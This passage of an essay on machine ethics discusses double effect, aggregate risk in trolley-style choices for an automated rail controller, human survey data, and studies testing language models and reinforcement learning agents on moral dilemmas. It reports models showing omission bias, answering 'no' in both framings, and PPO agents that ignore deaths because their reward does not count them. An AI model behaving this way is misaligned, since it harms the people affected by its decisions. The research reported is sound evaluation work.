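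Thoma's examples concern caution about risk, not absolute rules. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many coordinators would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer must settle 100 such independent cases at once. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has a less than half a percent chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing the gamble now looks unreasonable.

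The choice that looks safer can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, the expected number of deaths is 300 if the car stays in its lane and 200 if it changes lanes.

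Suppose the rail controller's brake works with probability 0.85. Brake then has 0.75 expected deaths, compared with 1 for Divert. A signaller who faces this choice only once might divert the wagon to rule out five deaths. Over 1,000 incidents, though, Brake would almost certainly lead to fewer deaths, about 750 compared with 1,000 for Divert.

Thoma finds serious problems with both views. If designers adopt the view of the whole fleet, they take over decisions that individuals used to make, and users are bound by choices they would have rejected. It seems unfair to hold a signaller responsible for five deaths when only the totals across the whole railway justify the gamble. If designers adopt the individual's view, they knowingly write a program that will almost certainly kill more people. Designers and users can't just share the decision, because they have to agree on what the decision is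 before they can negotiate about it. The fleet-wide view seems more convincing on a railway, where whoever writes the program is choosing for every controller at once, than for a device that acts for one person and puts only that person at risk.

Absolute rules sharpen the disagreement. If 1,000 controllers each push one cart with a 0.8 percent chance of a sleeper, the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is 99.97 percent. To keep the fleet's total risk below 1 percent, the designer would have to limit each push to about one chance in 100,000, which would rule out most rescues. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reply avoids this problem because the risk to each possible victim is the same however many controllers there are. But a designer who relies on it must knowingly approve a program that will almost certainly kill someone in the way the rule was meant to prevent.

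## Do people and AI systems judge by causal route?

Philosophers who argue about double effect start with cases they expect readers to judge as they do. Psychologists have presented the same cases to large numbers of people, and computer scientists have presented similar ones to language models.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey of this kind. It analysed the answers that 70,000 people gave on a website about what a man standing near the track should do in three trolley cases.

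| Case | What the man can do | Closest plan for the rail controller | Chose to sacrifice the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turn the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker | Divert | 81% |
| Loop | Turn it onto a track where one worker's body stops it | Divert on a looped siding | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of it, so that his body stops it | Block | 51% |

The percentages are averages of the countries' figures, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. One person dies and five live in every case, so people must be responding to more than the number of deaths.

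### Is it the means or the push?

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man dies as a means of saving the others, and someone has to push him. Loop removes the push but, on most readings, keeps the death as a means. Support falls by only 9 percentage points from Switch to Loop, then by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge.

*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* describes a pair of loop cases that John Mikhail used to test the distinction more cleanly. In both, a bystander can send a train onto a loop where something heavy will slow it down before it reaches the five people. In the first version the heavy thing is a man, and in the second it is an object with a man standing in front of it, who will die. Of the people who judged the first version, 52 percent called the diversion impermissible, compared with 38 percent for the second. Nobody pushes anyone in either version, so the 14-point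 gap is good evidence that some people care about means as such. Still, nearly half of the people who judged the first version would allow a death as a means when no push is involved.

*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies covering a total of 24,058 participants. The average difference between judgements of means and side effects was 0.87 standard deviations. Feltz and May call this small, though by the usual convention it is large. They found that the size of the effect depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact.

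These results are easier to compare as odds. In Feltz and May's average, the odds of a favourable judgement are about 4.9 times as high for a side effect as for a means. In Awad and colleagues' survey, the odds of endorsing the sacrifice were about 4.1 times as high in Switch as in Footbridge, but only 1.7 times as high as in Loop. The ratio for Mikhail's pair is 1.8. So the means distinction has a modest effect by itself and looks much bigger when combined with a push.

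This makes it hard to say what people would think of Block. The controller uses a motorised cart and touches nobody, so people's objections might be closer to those in Loop than to those in Footbridge. A designer therefore can't simply use the table's figure of 51 percent.

### Verdicts without reasons

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) found that people judged harm to be worse when it was caused by action rather than omission, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. When asked to explain their verdicts, people generally appealed to action and to contact, but not to the difference between means and side effect.

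Some psychologists infer that people apply the distinction unconsciously, as speakers apply rules of grammar that they couldn't state. If the railway asked the public to write rules for its controllers, it would probably get rules about acting and touching but none about means, even though the same people's judgments about particular cases would reflect all three.

*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* found that the preference for omissions extends beyond killing to a range of moral violations, including nonviolent ones.

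Max Kleiman-Weiner, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tried to predict such verdicts in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). Their model draws a diagram of the agent's choice and its effects, then infers what the agent intended by comparing what happened with what would have happened under other choices. It uses the inferred intention to predict how permissible people will find the act, and the researchers fitted it to judgements about both familiar and new trolley cases. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's later definition of intention relies on a similar comparison.)

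A good fit would show that judgements of intention and permissibility go together, but not which comes first. Knobe's experiments suggest that people may call a death intended because they already disapprove of the act.

### What can a survey tell the designer?

The order of these cases was constant, but people's willingness to sacrifice one person varied. Participants in the United States were much more willing to do so than those in China or Japan, and Asian countries also differed widely among themselves. The gap between Switch and Loop was fairly similar in countries with large samples, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied a good deal.

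Awad and colleagues link part of this variation to "relational mobility", how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across the 23 countries with data on it, its correlation with willingness to sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. They argue that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which matters more where lost friends are hard to replace. If that is right, some people reject Block partly because of what accepting it would suggest about them, which doesn't give the controller a reason to agree with them. But the evidence is a correlation between countries, and most of it comes from a handful of Asian ones.

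The sample is also limited, because participants found the website themselves and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Surveys outside that group can find different levels of support for sacrificing one person to save several. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, for example, reports high acceptance in a horticultural community in Nicaragua.

If the designer accepts the figures anyway, they support ranking Divert above looped Divert, and looped Divert above pushing someone. They don't show that pushing is wrong, because a bare majority said the man should do it. The percentages also don't measure how much worse one plan is than another. A survey asking people to choose between Block and Divert would be unanimous even if everyone thought Block was only very slightly worse.

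The three cases also leave out Brake, since every outcome in them is certain. And they ask about a man, not the machine the railway wants to know about. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found in 2015 that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents, so even a good survey about signallers might not show what people want from a controller.

### Early tests of language models

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60 percent of people found the act permissible, "no" if fewer than 40 percent did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They then checked how often language models gave the same label.

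GPT-4 did best, agreeing with people on 41.9 percent of the stories. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8 percent, because people's answers made 29 of the 62 stories ambiguous. GPT-4 did separate the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" stories better than chance, scoring 0.74 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5.

Nie and colleagues estimated how each feature of a story affected the answers by subtracting the average rate of "yes" for stories without it from the average for stories with it. No model clearly judged harm as a side effect more favourably than harm as a means, but ChatGPT and GPT-4, like people, judged the use of personal force more harshly. However, this method works best when the features vary independently, and stories borrowed from different papers may differ in many ways at once. If most stories about means also involved a push, the subtraction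 would mix the two effects.

### Dilemmas built from causal templates

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided this problem by starting from causal diagrams. Each scenario comes in eight versions, which combine three choices:

- **Means or side effect.** The harm either leads to the good result or plays no part in it.
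- **Avoidable or inevitable.** The inevitable versions add an outside cause that would produce the harm anyway, like a second wagon that will hit the siding worker whatever the controller does.
- **Action or omission.** The agent either causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it.

GPT-4 then turned the diagrams into stories by filling in a person, an opportunity, a harm and a benefit, which a program combined. This produced 50 scenarios and 400 test items. GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers had it write them separately.

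In a test of ten scenarios with mild harms, 100 people each rated 16 items. The table shows how the average ratings changed, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Change in the story | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | +0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable instead of inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | +0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action instead of omission | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | +0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

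People judged an act slightly less permissible when it used harm as a means, as expected, but whether the harm was avoidable mattered more. Fränken and colleagues report no clear difference between action and omission. However, the interval for permissibility excludes zero, and the effect is the opposite of what was expected: people found acting slightly more permissible than letting someone else act. The researchers suggest that failing to stop a colleague may seem different from leaving a trolley alone.

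The stories may explain why the effect of means was so small. In one, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while and disappoint them. The "means" version introduces this harm with the words "as a means to". But by the intervention test the residents' disappointment is a side effect, because the renovation would have worked just as well if they had all been happy to go elsewhere. Closing the park may be a real means, which brings back the closeness problem. Either way, the story tests the effect of the wording as much as the effect of the causal structure.

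GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern as people for means and for avoidable harm. They showed no clear difference between action and omission. Their permissibility ratings also correlated with people's. The results for intention are weaker evidence, since the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. All these models date from before 2025, so neither study shows how current ones judge.

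### Asking the question both ways round

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including some from 2025 and 2026, on action and omission rather than means and side effects. Each of its 218 scenarios comes in two versions with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. In one version, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering only if you tell them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them.

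A rail example would have two versions. In the first, a signaller at the points diverts the wagon only if the controller tells him to. In the second, he will divert it unless the controller stops him. A model that favours diverting the wagon should answer "yes" to giving the instruction and "no" to stopping him. If it answers "no" both times, five people die in the first version and one in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

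| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |

These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. The researchers had a language model play five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only scenarios on which two of them consistently favored opposite outcomes. On a random sample of the full pool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice only 8.3 percent of the time. The new scenarios have no human comparison, but Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 pairs by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in which language models showed more omission bias than people.

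"Bias" may also be the wrong word for some of these answers. Someone who agrees with Thomson's later view, that a bystander may not kill one person to save five, would refuse to give the signaller his instruction. She could also refuse to stop him, since that would send the wagon back towards the five. The two refusals lead to different outcomes, but both follow from a principle about what she herself may do. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. We would need a model's reasons, or its answers across many related cases, to tell whether it is following such a principle or just tends to say "no".

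Small changes in the instructions had large effects, which suggests that habit plays a big part. Across the eight models in the main experiment, the average rate of double "no" answers was 30 percent. It fell to 14 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and to about 21 percent when it asked for a general moral principle first. Both changes also produced more double "yes" answers. Telling models to imagine the reversed case raised the rate of double "no" answers to 57 percent. Lee and colleagues think this happens because the model commits to a tentative answer and then rationalises it. A controller whose verdict on Divert depends on such details doesn't have a stable moral ranking to follow.

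### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 trolley-style problems in which a reinforcement learning agent has to act rather than answer questions. The agent moves around a grid towards a goal square while one or more trolleys run along tracks. It can step in four directions, stay put, switch an adjacent lever, or push an adjacent person, animal or robot by one square. Some problems offer only a lever or only a push, some offer both, and some let the agent sacrifice itself.

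The moral standard is a "morality chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm picks out a pattern, such as people dying or the agent's push harming somebody, and either requires or forbids it. A policy gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

(1 + sum of all the lower weights) / *β*,

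where *β* is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. If *β* is 0.01, a chain of two norms has weights of 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs any possible change on the lower one.

Take one norm against harming someone by a push and another against deaths, scored as 1 minus expected deaths divided by five. If pushing the occupied cart counts as a push, the controller's plans get these scores:

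| Plan | Avoiding personal harm comes first | Minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9950 | 0.0050 |
| Divert | 0.9990 | 0.8010 |
| Block | 0.0040 | 0.7960 |
| Brake | 0.9985 | 0.7015 |

Divert ranks first in both orders. In the first column, however, a controller that always lets five people die scores 0.995, only 0.004 less than one that saves them. A nearly perfect score may therefore mean only that the agent obeys the first norm.

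The chain also includes the push but not the causal role of the death. Looped Divert would score the same as ordinary Divert, even though the siding worker's body saves the five in the looped version. Block would score just as badly if the cart were so heavy that the worker inside made no difference. Rosen and colleagues mention counterfactual norms as future work, and a norm against using a death as a means would be a norm of this kind. They also acknowledge that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force.

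### How the agents did

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents. One acts at random. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, is trained only on the task's reward, which is 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 100 if the agent is harmed and minus 1 for each step. "PPO Shaped" is trained on the same reward minus a penalty for violating the chain. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping that penalty below a limit.

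The table gives some of the average scores. The "deaths first" chain ranks harm to humans above harm to animals and robots. The "personal harm first" chains rank harming a human by direct action above everything else. The one for the self-sacrifice problem also includes a lower-ranked norm against harm to the agent.

| Problem and chain | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
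| Lever only, deaths first | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Push only, personal harm first | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Push or lever, personal harm first | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice, personal harm first | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PPO Shaped scored highest in all 14 combinations of problem and chain that Rosen and colleagues report. Plain PPO usually did badly, as expected, because its reward does not reflect deaths. In the lever problem it did worse than the random agent, probably because it could reach its goal without touching the lever, while the random agent sometimes pulled it. The result for PPO-Lagrangian is more worrying, since that agent received the moral penalty and still scored 0.024.

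The last row shows how little a high score can mean. The random agent scored 0.955, more than CPO, though it had learned nothing.

PPO Shaped learned from a penalty calculated from the same chain that the researchers then used to grade it. Even the good results therefore show only that the method can teach an agent to follow a ranking someone else has supplied, at least in a small grid, and not that the agent can make moral judgements or recognise a harmful route by itself.

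The agent receives a penalty only the first time in an episode that it breaks a norm against a kind of action, such as pushing. After pushing one occupied cart, the controller would receive no further penalty under that norm for pushing a second. If the chain also counted deaths, the controller would still receive a penalty for the extra death, but at the much lower weight of a lower-ranked norm.

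### Saying and doing

None of these studies tests the same system on both judging and acting. The language models only judged written cases, while MoralityGym's agents acted but can't state a verdict. If a language model approves of Divert and disapproves of Block in written cases, that is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled a railway.

One reason is that a written case supplies the relevant facts. Fränken and colleagues' stories state that a harm is a means, and a trolley case lists the options and their outcomes. A controller has to find out for itself that the cart is occupied and that the collision is what will stop the wagon. The test with 18 harms described earlier addresses this difference. Another reason is that an agent has a task to finish. Plain PPO's scores show what can happen when the reward for finishing it doesn't account for the people on the track.

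People aren't consistent either. Nie and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars by Kallioinen and colleagues (2019), which found that what people tend to do differs starkly from what they want others to do. A model trained on human approval might therefore learn to give the verdicts people like to hear from others.

Researchers could measure the gap by giving one language-model agent the same dilemma twice, first as a story to judge and then as a simulated railway to operate. They would need to include looped and heavy-cart versions to distinguish an agent that avoids using people from one that merely avoids pushing them. If the agent condemned Block in writing but then pushed the cart, a third run in which it was told that the cart was occupied would help explain why. An agent that stopped pushing had probably failed to notice the worker earlier, while one that still pushed had noticed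 and pushed anyway.
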